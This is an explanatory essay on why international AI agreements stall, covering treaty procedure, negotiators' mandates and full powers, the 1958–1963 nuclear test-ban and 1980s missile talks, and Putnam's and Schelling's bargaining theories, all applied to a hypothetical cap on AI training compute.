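# Why international AI agreements stall: negotiators' mandates, absent major powers and the record of failed treaties

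## How an international agreement is made, and where it can stop

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of commitments between governments about how they, and the companies under their laws, develop or use the technology. Governments have discussed such commitments for more than a decade, at first for weapons that select their own targets and later for the most capable general-purpose models. The talks have produced principles, summit declarations, a European convention and several standing dialogues, but no binding limit on how powerful an AI model anyone may build. A working treaty requires a series of separate consents, and talks can stop at any of them.

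### What there would be to limit

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model of one year may look ordinary two years later. Developers train such a model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 32 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and a thousand such chips running without pause would need about twelve days. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

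Deployment comes after training, when the developer uses the model or releases it to others. States might want to limit training separately because it is easier to monitor. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips, which Scher and colleagues argue makes inspection practical, whereas a developer who publishes a finished model cannot recall the copies. A limit on training also applies before a worrying model exists, and it lets people keep using existing models. Limits on deployment target harmful uses more directly, such as a particular kind of weapon, but the developer still has the model.

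A training limit that looks strict when countries sign it becomes weaker each year, because better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to halt the race to superintelligence, accept this and would also restrict some AI research. Inspectors would then have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers as well as on tracking chips.

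### From the decision to negotiate to an adopted text

Suppose 150 states meet to consider a treaty that would cap training compute and let inspectors into large data centres. They include the United States and China, where most frontier AI development takes place.

Before states can bargain over the cap, they have to agree to negotiate. They do so in a forum mandate, the decision that sets out what a conference or expert group may do. A group with a mandate to "discuss" can meet for years and properly produce only a report, while a mandate to "negotiate" points to a text that states can accept or reject. At a weapons conference in Geneva in November 2026, some delegations objected to "negotiate" and the participants settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Where a forum works by consensus, a decision passes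 only if no participating state formally objects, so every state has to tolerate the mandate. When the process stops at this point, it is hard to see from outside because the meetings continue.

Each government then instructs its delegates on what they may accept, offer or refuse. For a cap on AI training, the foreign ministry would first have to get the agreement of the defence ministry, the intelligence services and whichever department looks after the technology industry. Instructions are easily confused with credentials and full powers, two documents that a delegate carries. Credentials admit a delegate to a conference and, according to the glossary of South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, can also authorise the delegate to negotiate and adopt a text. Full powers formally authorise a named person to represent the state in adopting or signing a treaty. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook*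 (2012) explains that presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can sign without full powers, but anyone else needs them. A delegate may hold full powers and still have instructions to agree to nothing. To an observer this looks like delay, because the delegate promises to consult the capital and the session adjourns without anyone having refused anything.

Bargaining comes next, usually over a draft in which square brackets mark the disputed words. It can succeed only if there is a bargaining range, meaning outcomes that every necessary party prefers to no agreement. If one government will accept no cap below 10²⁶ FLOP, because its companies already train near that level, and another will accept no cap above 10²⁵, then no number suits both, and more time won't help. The negotiators would have to add something else that one side values, perhaps access to chips or lighter inspections.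 Each government also has a win-set, the set of agreements that would get the approval it needs at home. When talks stop at this stage, the same words stay in brackets from one draft to the next.

Adoption fixes a treaty's wording but does not make it binding. The default rules come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The United States signed it in 1970 and has never ratified it, though American governments treat much of it as customary law, the rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation. Under Article 9, an international conference adopts a text by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. If all 150 states vote, 100 can adopt the compute treaty even if the United States and China both vote against it. Under consensus, any state present could block it alone. Failure at this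 stage is the most visible kind, because the final session ends without an agreed text.

### From signature to withdrawal

Each government decides separately whether to sign. Most treaties between many states provide for simple signature, which signals an intention to join but creates no duty to carry out the treaty's terms. However, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention obliges a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A signatory that rushed through an enormous training run before the cap took effect might violate this obligation. Missing signatories are the visible sign of trouble at this stage, and which states are missing matters more than how many.

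Ratification is a state's final consent to be bound, usually after approval at home. The interval after signature gives governments time to win that approval and pass any laws they need. In the United States, the Senate must approve a treaty by two thirds of the senators present, so a president can sign a treaty and still be unable to ratify it. After a favourable vote, the state must still complete the international act of ratification, which the United Nations handbook warns against confusing with national approval. For treaties in the UN's care, this means depositing a signed instrument with the Secretary-General. There is generally no deadline, so a country can stall at this stage with little notice and remain a signatory for decades without ratifying.

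A treaty enters into force, and becomes binding on its parties, once the conditions in its text are met. Often the condition is a set number of ratifications or equivalent acts, such as the sixty needed for the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 instead requires ratification by every state listed in its annex, and thirty years later it is still not in force. Both conditions are minimum participation clauses, and either kind would pose a problem for an AI treaty. A clause requiring sixty ratifications from any states could let the treaty take effect without binding the United States or China, while a clause naming both countries would let either one block the treaty by not ratifying it.

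Drafters have tried a middle way, as in the handbook's example of the 2006 tropical timber agreement. Its conditions for definitive entry into force included joining by a number of consumer governments that together accounted for 60 per cent of world imports. A similar clause for AI could require a share of the world's AI chips, but if one country holds most of the chips, a high threshold would give that country a veto.

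Once in force, the treaty binds only its parties. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention rules out obligations for an outside state without its consent, and Article 27 bars a party from using its domestic law to excuse noncompliance. Compliance then depends on verification, the means by which parties check on each other, and on what they may do about a breach. Under Article 60, the other parties can unanimously suspend or end a treaty after a material breach. Any one of them may also suspend it for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position. A secret training run far above the cap would arguably do that, since each party had held back on the understanding that the others would too. Outsiders may see a failure at this stage, for example if inspectors are refused entry, but they may see nothing if the cheating stays hidden.

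A state can leave a treaty without anyone else's permission if the treaty has a withdrawal clause. If it has no such clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it. The state must then give at least twelve months' notice. Delegates to the compute treaty would have reason to argue over the notice period, because a state could use that time to assemble chips for a training run that starts the day it leaves.

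### Treaties and political declarations

Many AI texts skip most of these steps. A political declaration records what governments say they intend, without creating legal obligations between them. It needs no ratification and never enters into force, and a government that ignores it loses some credibility but breaks no law. Whether a text is a treaty depends on whether the states meant to bind themselves, not on its title. The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever they call it.

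Some understandings are looser still, with nothing in writing. After President Trump met President Xi in China in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Article 3 of the Vienna Convention allows for unwritten agreements to have legal force, but in this case there is no text for a legislature to approve or for the other side to cite.

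Declarations are attractive because a head of government can usually endorse one quickly, without asking a legislature. The next government can drop the policy just as quickly, and some countries decline to endorse even a text without legal force. The United States backed the Bletchley Declaration on AI in 2023 but declined to endorse the Paris one in 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

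Governments discuss AI mainly in these places:

- **The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW):** a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, whose parties meet in Geneva and discuss autonomous weapons by consensus.
- **The military AI summits:** a series that began in The Hague in 2023 and issues non-binding texts on responsible military use.
- **The general AI summits:** meetings of leaders, officials and companies that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and end in non-binding declarations.
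- **The United Nations dialogue:** the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting for all member states, which the UN launched in September 2025 and which, CSIS notes, leaves out military uses.
- **The Council of Europe convention:** a binding treaty of 2024 on AI and human rights, open to some countries outside Europe.
- **The US-China talks:** a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September, together with a channel for serious AI incidents that The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes.

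### Stalls, collapses and hollow agreements

A stall is a negotiation that continues, or is renewed, without coming closer to commitments. The CCW talks on autonomous weapons are the obvious AI case. In November 2026, after more than ten years of discussion, states agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief calling this a "significant achievement". She has a point, because government experts had already reached consensus on elements of a possible text. But Anews also reports that it is undecided whether the text will be binding, so the talks are about as far from commitments as they were before.

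Negotiations can collapse, as they did over inspection rules for the Biological Weapons Convention. States had spent six years drafting the rules when the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiating group never resumed its work.

A hollow agreement is one that has entered into force but does not bind the states it most needs to constrain. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has been in force since 2021, and no state that has nuclear weapons has joined. Its supporters would dislike the label because they hope the treaty will stigmatise the weapons over time, but it does not yet limit existing arsenals. A compute treaty would be in the same position if sixty states ratified it and none of them had frontier AI developers.

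### Three explanations

When AI talks fail in one of these ways, observers tend to give one of three explanations. The first is that the delegates lack the authority to conclude a deal, even though one may be available. The second is that governments fixed their positions before the talks began, and no feasible argument or concession would change them. The third is that a major power stays out, whether by not attending, endorsing, signing or ratifying, or by withdrawing, and the others either give up or settle for an agreement with little substance.

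One way to tell these causes apart is to ask what would have changed the result. If the compute treaty stalled because delegates lacked authority, sending ministers with wider instructions should revive it. If the positions were fixed, the ministers would repeat what their delegates had said. If a major power was absent, the participating states might agree on the whole text and still have no effective cap. A weak forum mandate can also stop talks, but some government must have withheld a stronger one, and its reasons need explaining too.

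In practice the causes overlap. A government that has already decided against a cap may send a junior delegation with instructions to accept nothing, and then decline to sign. All three explanations fit that case, although the early decision was the main cause. The causes are easy to mistake for one another, partly because governments have reasons to disguise them. A delegate who says "I have no instructions on this point" may be telling the truth or politely refusing, and the other delegations may not learn which until the capital answers, if it does.

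## What delegates are allowed to agree to

Other delegations can learn from a delegate's papers whether that person may sign a treaty. The terms the delegate's government would accept are in the delegate's instructions, which governments usually keep secret.

### Full powers, instructions and agreement ad referendum

Full powers are documents that establish only who may act for a state. Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also lets a person act without them if the states concerned evidently meant to accept that. In either case, the authority to act doesn't determine what the text may contain, so an ambassador with valid full powers may still have to consult their government before accepting even a minor change in wording.

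Under Article 47 of the Convention, a state cannot invalidate its consent to a treaty on the grounds that its envoy ignored a restriction, unless it told the other negotiating states about the restriction beforehand. A government that distrusts its envoy's judgement therefore has good reason to withhold full powers until the text is final.

Negotiators who find a bargain outside their instructions can still accept it ad referendum, meaning subject to their capital's approval. Usually this is an informal understanding about a draft. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also allows a delegate to sign a treaty ad referendum, which counts as a full signature only if the state confirms it. Two delegates can use the procedure to find out whether a deal is possible without committing their governments, because either capital can still reject it.

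Governments limit what delegates can agree to partly to keep control. A treaty usually affects several ministries, and a delegate who improvises may give away something that the defence ministry had only agreed to discuss. Referring a question home also delays the talks, which suits a government that is losing the argument or wants to finish a weapons programme first. Strict limits also help in bargaining, because it is hard to pressure a delegate who has no authority to concede.

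### Two conferences in Geneva in 1958

The nuclear test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963 are a good case for studying negotiators' instructions, because many of the American records are now open. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reproduces 65 of them. Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and public fear of fallout pushed all three towards a ban. The difficulty was underground testing, because a small nuclear explosion underground can look like an earthquake on a seismograph.

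President Eisenhower, the British prime minister Harold Macmillan and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to put this problem to scientists first. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva in the summer of 1958. Its joint report concluded that 170 control posts in and around Eurasia and North America would detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. (A kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT.) On 22 August, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did the same. The three governments opened treaty talks on 31 October.

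The experts could agree because their governments had asked them what instruments could detect, and their answer bound nobody. Their report was vague about who would staff the posts and how the control organisation would decide to send inspectors. The diplomats spent the next four years on those questions. American and Chinese engineers could perhaps agree in the same way on how reliably power readings reveal a large AI training run, without settling who may enter the data centre.

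Even technical findings were hard to separate from delegates' instructions. In January 1959 the Americans reported new data suggesting that underground tests were harder to identify than the experts had thought. The Soviet delegation refused to reopen the matter. The Soviets were right to doubt the American figures, which relied on an overestimate of the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but secrecy delayed the correction for years. In another round of technical talks late in 1959, Soviet scientists privately accepted an American argument that a country could muffle a blast by setting it off in a huge cavity. In public sessions "they denied it", Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the US delegation, wrote in a letter reproduced by Burr and Montford. The argument had apparently persuaded the scientists, but presumably they were still not allowed to say so in public.

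A second conference, on preventing surprise attack, opened in Geneva on 10 November 1958 and made no progress. The chief American delegate, William Foster, came to discuss technical matters. The Soviet side wanted to discuss abolishing foreign bases and cutting conventional forces. Soviet broadcasters complained, in programs translated by the CIA, that Foster called it a meeting of technical experts and spoke of "reducing" the danger of surprise attack rather than "preventing" it. These broadcasts were propaganda, but *Conference at Geneva*, a N.Z. Press Association report from the time, also describes a deadlock over the agenda from the first day. The conference adjourned on 18 December without a date to resume.

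Giving either delegation more authority within its brief would have done little good. Even with a free hand on every technical question, Foster would have had nothing to offer on foreign bases. The governments had agreed to meet without agreeing on the meeting's purpose, and only they could settle that.

### How many inspections

The test-ban talks went on, and the argument narrowed to on-site inspections, visits by a team to the place where instruments had recorded an unexplained tremor. Burr and Montford's documents give these figures for the yearly inspections on Soviet territory that each side would accept:

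| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| August 1962 | Number left open | None |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10, with 5 as a private limit | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Dropped from the treaty | None |

The Western figures came from a rule of thumb that inspectors should be able to visit about one in five unidentified events. The Soviet figures had more to do with secrecy. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. He had some grounds for suspicion, since Eisenhower had spoken of the value of getting "qualified observers" into the country. President Kennedy needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff could have defeated a treaty by testifying against it.

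The two sides seemed to be nearing agreement at the end of 1962. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting what he took to be an American offer of two to four inspections. Washington replied that it had made no such offer. The offer had supposedly come from Arthur Dean, who led the US delegation to the disarmament conference in Geneva and had talked privately in New York with Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister.

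Dean (1963) gave his own version in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*. His instructions had told him not to discuss the number of inspections until Moscow accepted the principle of compulsory inspection. When Kuznetsov asked in late October whether two or three would do, Dean replied "emphatically no", but added that the Soviets would find the Americans reasonable if they accepted the principle. When the two met again the day after the American elections in November, Kuznetsov read out a memorandum from Khrushchev that allowed at most two or three inspections, apparently by invitation. He also reminded Dean that he had earlier spoken of a "small" number. Dean then decided to tell him that "small" meant nearer eight to ten. Kuznetsov also wanted the Americans to accept three automatic seismic stations, but Dean answered that he had "no authority whatsoever" to do so.

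Historians cannot fully check this account. Burr and Montford found no American record of the October conversation, though Dean's interpreter supported him. But according to the US State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Dean claimed that there had been no interpreter, and that he had mentioned eight to ten inspections, of which only two had to be in areas without earthquakes. The figure of two in the Soviet version may have come from that remark, or the Soviets may have heard what they hoped to hear.

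A Soviet official named Zhukov claimed that Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had also said two or three inspections would be enough, and that Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked" when Kennedy refused. Zhukov told this to Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had visited Khrushchev, and Cousins told Secretary of State Rusk, who recorded it in *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*. The account is third-hand, and Zhukov had an interest in making Kennedy feel responsible. But if Khrushchev did believe that three inspections would settle the matter, Dean's instructions had helped to mislead him. For months they kept Dean from naming a number and left him with words such as "small" and "reasonable", which a hopeful listener could take to mean a particular figure.

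Foster, who by now ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had authority to compromise in the talks that followed, but they still produced no deal. He met Soviet envoys ten times between 14 and 31 January 1963. Kennedy had authorised him to settle for five inspections a year, which left a gap of two or three. Burr and Montford report that the Soviets were not interested in any number above three, and doubt that a compromise on the number would have been enough, because other problems remained. Moscow then ended the meetings. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the talks, American officials thought Moscow still wanted a treaty and hoped for better terms in a larger forum. In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection.

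### Ten days in Moscow

By the time Western envoys went to Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev had changed his position. In a speech in East Berlin on 2 July, he called for a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The ban would not require inspections, because tests in those places could be detected from outside the country. The Americans had suggested such limited bans in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev had rejected them.

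Kennedy sent Averell Harriman, a senior diplomat who had dealt with Khrushchev before. His instructions of 10 July were to seek a comprehensive ban, but they gave him wide discretion to conclude a limited one, and Rusk wanted him to be able to do so "on the spot". Macmillan sent Lord Hailsham, with instructions to follow the American lead. Harriman reported in *Telegram 233 from London, July 12* that the two teams had agreed in London that day to discuss a comprehensive ban at least long enough to show that they still preferred it.

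At the first meeting, on 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three inspections he had offered before. This ended the prospect of a comprehensive ban, and the negotiators turned to the limited one. Harriman's *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17* lists those present two days later: the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, with ten advisers, Hailsham with five and Harriman with six. The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July. The three governments signed it on 5 August, the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October.

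The Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, did not ban underground tests, and both superpowers conducted them routinely. Negotiators did not complete a ban on all tests until the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.

The history of the draft suggests that the quick agreement depended more on Soviet willingness than on powerful envoys. In August 1962 Kennedy and Macmillan had announced that their representatives could negotiate a limited ban, and Dean had instructions to propose one if the comprehensive treaty failed. The Soviets refused. Less than a year later they accepted the same draft with two exceptions, according to the Office of the Historian. Western delegates had authority to conclude a limited ban on both occasions, but by 1963 Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, with which he was quarrelling bitterly, and the Cuban missile crisis had made both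 sides more interested in an agreement. Harriman's rank and his access to Kennedy probably explain how fast the drafting went once the Soviets were willing to agree.

Harriman was also less free than his reputation suggests. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* shows that a follow-up cable during the talks changed one of his instructions to win more support in Congress. Gromyko wanted the closing communiqué to mention a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, and Harriman thought the Americans should meet him part of the way on the wording. Kennedy approved a telegram telling Harriman to insist on acceptable language, because Washington believed that the Soviets wanted the treaty too much to break off, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram 295 from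 Moscow, July 23* records that Hailsham told Gromyko on the same subject that there were "definite limitations in his instructions". Those limitations may well have been real, but they were also useful to him in the negotiation.

The day before the initialling, officials in Washington noticed a problem in the text. Article I banned weapon tests "or any other nuclear explosion", and opponents in the Senate might claim that this outlawed the use of nuclear weapons in war. Another *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*, from the Office of the Historian, shows the president, Rusk and other advisers discussing the problem while the negotiators in Moscow were in session and the American delegation waited for further instructions. A member of Harriman's team telephoned the White House to say that the delegation thought the fix would be worse than the problem. Before the meeting ended,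 Kennedy decided that Harriman should raise the point with Khrushchev in conversation instead of reopening the text. The envoys in Moscow often had to ask permission, and the talks kept moving because they could reach someone with the authority to give it.

### The walk in the woods

Negotiators have also tried going beyond their instructions. In November 1981 the United States and the Soviet Union began talks in Geneva on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union had already deployed its SS-20s, and NATO planned to answer with 572 American cruise and Pershing II missiles. After eight months of formal meetings without a result, the American and Soviet chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, met near a mountainside restaurant on 16 July 1982 and worked out their own bargain.

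Under Nitze's scheme, the Soviets would make sharp cuts in their SS-20s, while the United States would limit its cruise missiles and have no need for the Pershing IIs. *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter in the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, says he "had exceeded his authority", though he kept his job. Both capitals repudiated the scheme, according to Time's *A Soviet Walkout*.

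The two men found terms in the woods that both could accept, and their governments only had to approve them. Washington and Moscow had no such common ground, so the delegates' narrow instructions were not the only obstacle to an agreement. The Foreign Service Journal (2012) goes further and describes the negotiations of those years as "ritualized time-fillers", conducted while everyone waited to see whether NATO would stay united enough to deploy its missiles. That may be unfair to Nitze, who seems to have wanted an agreement, but it fits how the governments behaved.

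An authorised approach also failed. In November 1983 Kvitsinsky asked Nitze to meet him in Geneva's botanic garden and said he was "under instructions" to pass on a message. He indicated that Moscow would be receptive if the United States proposed that each side cut 572 weapons, which for the Americans meant cancelling the whole deployment. Nitze's government told him to reject it outright. According to Time, Soviet ambassadors in five West European capitals delivered letters the next day claiming that Nitze had made the proposal himself. A government that has seen this happen will be slow to let its delegates explore ideas on their own.

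The two countries agreed in 1987 to ban this whole class of missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. The Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016) attributes the agreement mainly to NATO's unity, Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power and Moscow's conclusion that losing its own missiles was better than facing the Pershing IIs. None of these reasons concerns how much freedom the negotiators had.

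### Whether missing authority is a cause

Most of these cases don't support the claim that talks fail because delegates lack authority. Foster had authority in January 1963 and still failed. Nitze and Kvitsinsky exceeded theirs, and their governments, which did not want the result, overruled them. The best evidence for the claim comes from the spring of 1960. By then the test-ban negotiators had agreed on the outline of a treaty that would ban all but small underground tests, with a moratorium on the small ones. The Geneva delegates could not settle the two remaining questions, the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium, because Khrushchev refused to discuss inspection numbers below the level of heads of government. The leaders were to meet in Paris in May, but on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory. The summit collapsed, ending the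 chance of an agreement there.

If the delegates had been free to agree on the number of inspections in April, they might have had a treaty before the U-2 took off. The odds were probably low, because when Moscow let its delegates discuss numbers in July, they offered three inspections a year and the West wanted twenty. The U-2 affair had worsened relations by then, and a leader in Paris might have gone further than a delegate in Geneva, but a gap of seventeen inspections a year was wide even for a summit.

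Narrow instructions can therefore prevent a deal that is nearly ready, because the delay gives something else time to go wrong. They can also mislead the other side, as Dean's did. But missing authority is the main cause only if the government wants an agreement that its delegate cannot yet accept, and the government's actions show whether it does. A willing government sends new instructions quickly once someone makes a serious offer. It adopts a package that its delegate accepted ad referendum, or sends a more senior person who then closes the gap. If the government is unwilling, the more senior person repeats the old position, as Gromyko might have done in Moscow if Khrushchev had not moved first.

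A government's slow answer is weaker evidence of unwillingness than it looks, because the government may be divided. In 1959 the State Department wanted to keep negotiating for a comprehensive ban while the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon pressed to resume testing, and American policy moved slowly as a result. Comparing answers to different questions can help explain a delay. Suppose a delegation to the compute treaty gets a reply within a day on how to define an AI chip, but has had none after four months on whether inspectors may enter data centres. Its communications evidently work, so the lack of an answer on inspectors comes from disagreement or refusal at home.

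Outsiders often have to judge a delegation's position without knowing its instructions. Foster had secret permission to go down to five inspections, but anyone watching in January 1963 would have seen the American delegation holding out for eight. Russia's reported lack of instructions at the Geneva weapons talks in November 2026 would also be hard to interpret without knowing whether instructions followed within weeks or the delegation returned to the next session still without them.

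## Positions fixed before the talks begin

Governments usually decide what they want before they send anyone to negotiate. By then the decision may be hard to change, because ministries have argued over it, the legislature may have voted on it, and the head of government may have announced it publicly. The other countries had no part in making it. Whether an agreement is still possible depends on how much room for compromise the decision leaves, and on whether it reflects what the country needs or only what its leaders have said.

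### Bargaining abroad and at home

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international bargaining as a two-level game. At the first level, governments bargain with one another. At the second, each government seeks approval for the deal at home. Besides legislators, the approvers include any ministry, army or trade union that can stop the government from carrying out the deal. They can only accept or reject it, because an amendment would reopen the talks abroad. They therefore compare the deal with having no deal, and may accept one that few of them like.

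Suppose two states, A and B, are negotiating a ceiling on the compute used to train any single AI model. A has the larger AI companies, and its legislature would approve any ceiling from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP. B's legislature is more worried about powerful models and would approve anything from 10²⁴ to about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These ranges are the states' win-sets, and they overlap between 10²⁵ and 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the two leaders would also prefer a treaty in that overlap to none, the overlap is the bargaining range. A would like a ceiling near the top of it, while B would like one near the bottom.

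Then A's president promises an election rally that he will never accept a ceiling below 10²⁶. The chips, the companies and the dangers have not changed, but his party can no longer vote for a lower ceiling without humiliating him. A's win-set now starts at 10²⁶, about three times the highest ceiling that B would accept, so no ceiling is acceptable to both countries.

A deadlock caused by the president's promise looks much the same from outside as one that arises because A's legislature was never willing to go below 10²⁶, but the remedies differ. If the two countries' interests never overlapped, B has to offer A something else of value. If the promise caused the deadlock, the old bargain still suits both countries, and the president needs a way to accept it without appearing to break his word. B could test which problem it has by offering to call 3 × 10²⁵ a threshold, above which a joint body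 might license larger runs. If the president welcomes this even though the body would issue few licences, his promise was the main obstacle. If he demands a licence for every large run his companies have planned, A has a real conflict of interest with B.

Putnam expects a small win-set where the people who must approve a deal believe they would lose little without one, which he thinks is common in large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States. Requiring a large majority for approval also shrinks the win-set, as does publicity when it brings in groups that don't much mind if the talks fail.

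A government that settles its internal disagreements before it negotiates can rule out a deal that the people who must approve it would accept. Putnam's example of this can be adapted to an AI treaty. Suppose 45 per cent of country A's legislators want inspectors in data centres and would prefer no treaty to one that relies on remote monitoring. Another 45 per cent want remote monitoring and would prefer no treaty to one with inspectors. The remaining 10 per cent would accept either but prefer remote monitoring. Either treaty would pass with 55 per cent if the only alternative were no treaty. But if the government asks the legislators to choose between the two beforehand, remote monitoring wins, and the delegates leave with instructions to accept nothing else. If country B then insists on inspectors, the talks will fail, even though A's legislature would have passed a treaty with inspectors.

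Much the same can happen when each ministry writes the position on its own subject. In the law of the sea negotiations, the US Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining. The group with the greatest interest in a subject tends to hold the most extreme view of it, and Putnam warns that a package of such positions will almost certainly be unacceptable to other governments.

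Putnam's main case is the successful 1978 economic summit in Bonn. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt of West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of national output, and President Carter agreed to free American oil prices by the end of 1980. Both policies already had powerful supporters in their own governments. Those supporters had been losing the argument at home, and foreign pressure helped them win it. Putnam concedes that it is hard to prove what would have happened without the summit. But if he is right, divisions at home made the agreement possible, and a German government united against stimulus would have had nothing to offer.

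The need for approval at home also means that promises can fail in two ways. In voluntary defection, a government could keep its promise but breaks it for its own advantage, as A would by secretly training a model above the ceiling. In involuntary defection, a government wants to keep its promise but its approvers won't let it. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress never approved the change. Other governments may struggle to tell the two kinds apart, since a government that has changed its mind can blame its legislature. Fear of either kind can be enough to stop a deal. Carter's negotiators at Bonn therefore had to persuade the others both that Congress limited what he could promise and that he could deliver what he did promise.

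### Tied hands

A negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet and believes it must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

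Governments have their own versions of the bet. They can make public statements that would make any concession humiliating, or negotiate under a law that the legislature won't meet in time to change. They can also send an agent whose instructions are inflexible and known to the other side. If A's president in the compute talks had promised never to go below 2.5 × 10²⁵, B could have accepted that figure, and the bargaining range would have shrunk to the part A liked best. His actual promise of 10²⁶ failed because it was higher than any figure B could accept.

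A commitment puts pressure on the other side only if that side can see it. A secret limit, such as Kennedy's private floor of five inspections in 1963, restricts only the delegate.

If both sides use the tactic, they can lose an agreement that both wanted. Suppose A promises never to go below 2.5 × 10²⁵ and, on the same day, B promises never to go above 1.5 × 10²⁵. Either promise alone would have produced a treaty that favored the side making it, but together they leave no figure that both can accept. Schelling describes the same problem with two people who bargain by letter, each of whom may sign a final offer before the other's arrives. The deadlock occurs when both sides can bind themselves, neither learns of the other's commitment in time, and backing down would be damaging. Governments that announce their aims at home in the months before a conference run this risk. Even a government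 that moves first can cause a deadlock if it misjudges how far the other can go.

Political commitments are seldom as firm as the buyer's bet. *Commitment Tactics* (2009) treats them as partial, meaning that a negotiator can revoke them but incurs a penalty. Dutta (2024), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, builds a model on Schelling's theory in which the parties either agree at once or make incompatible demands, wait, and then concede and incur a penalty. A deadlock caused by promises may therefore end once one government decides to accept the political damage of conceding. Delay could still ruin a compute treaty, because companies would meanwhile train models above the ceiling the two states might have agreed.

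Schelling suggests several ways to loosen fixed positions. The parties can bargain in secret, so that no audience can compare the result with the opening demand. They can add subjects to the talks until the result is hard to compare with that demand. One side can also help the other argue that a concession fits its principles. All of these weaken commitments, so a government that expects to win by committing itself in advance will resist them.

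He also observes that people can commit more convincingly to a principle or a round number than to a figure in between. This could make compute ceilings awkward to negotiate, because the obvious round numbers are powers of ten. Moving from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ cuts the permitted compute by 90%.

### Experiments on preparation and audiences

Psychologists have tested whether preparing a position makes negotiators less willing to move from it. In a typical experiment, lasting no more than two hours, volunteers played the representatives of a union and a company and bargained over a new contract. Beforehand, some planned a strategy with their own side while others only studied the issues. Both groups had prepared and knew the subject, but only the strategists had decided what to hold out for.

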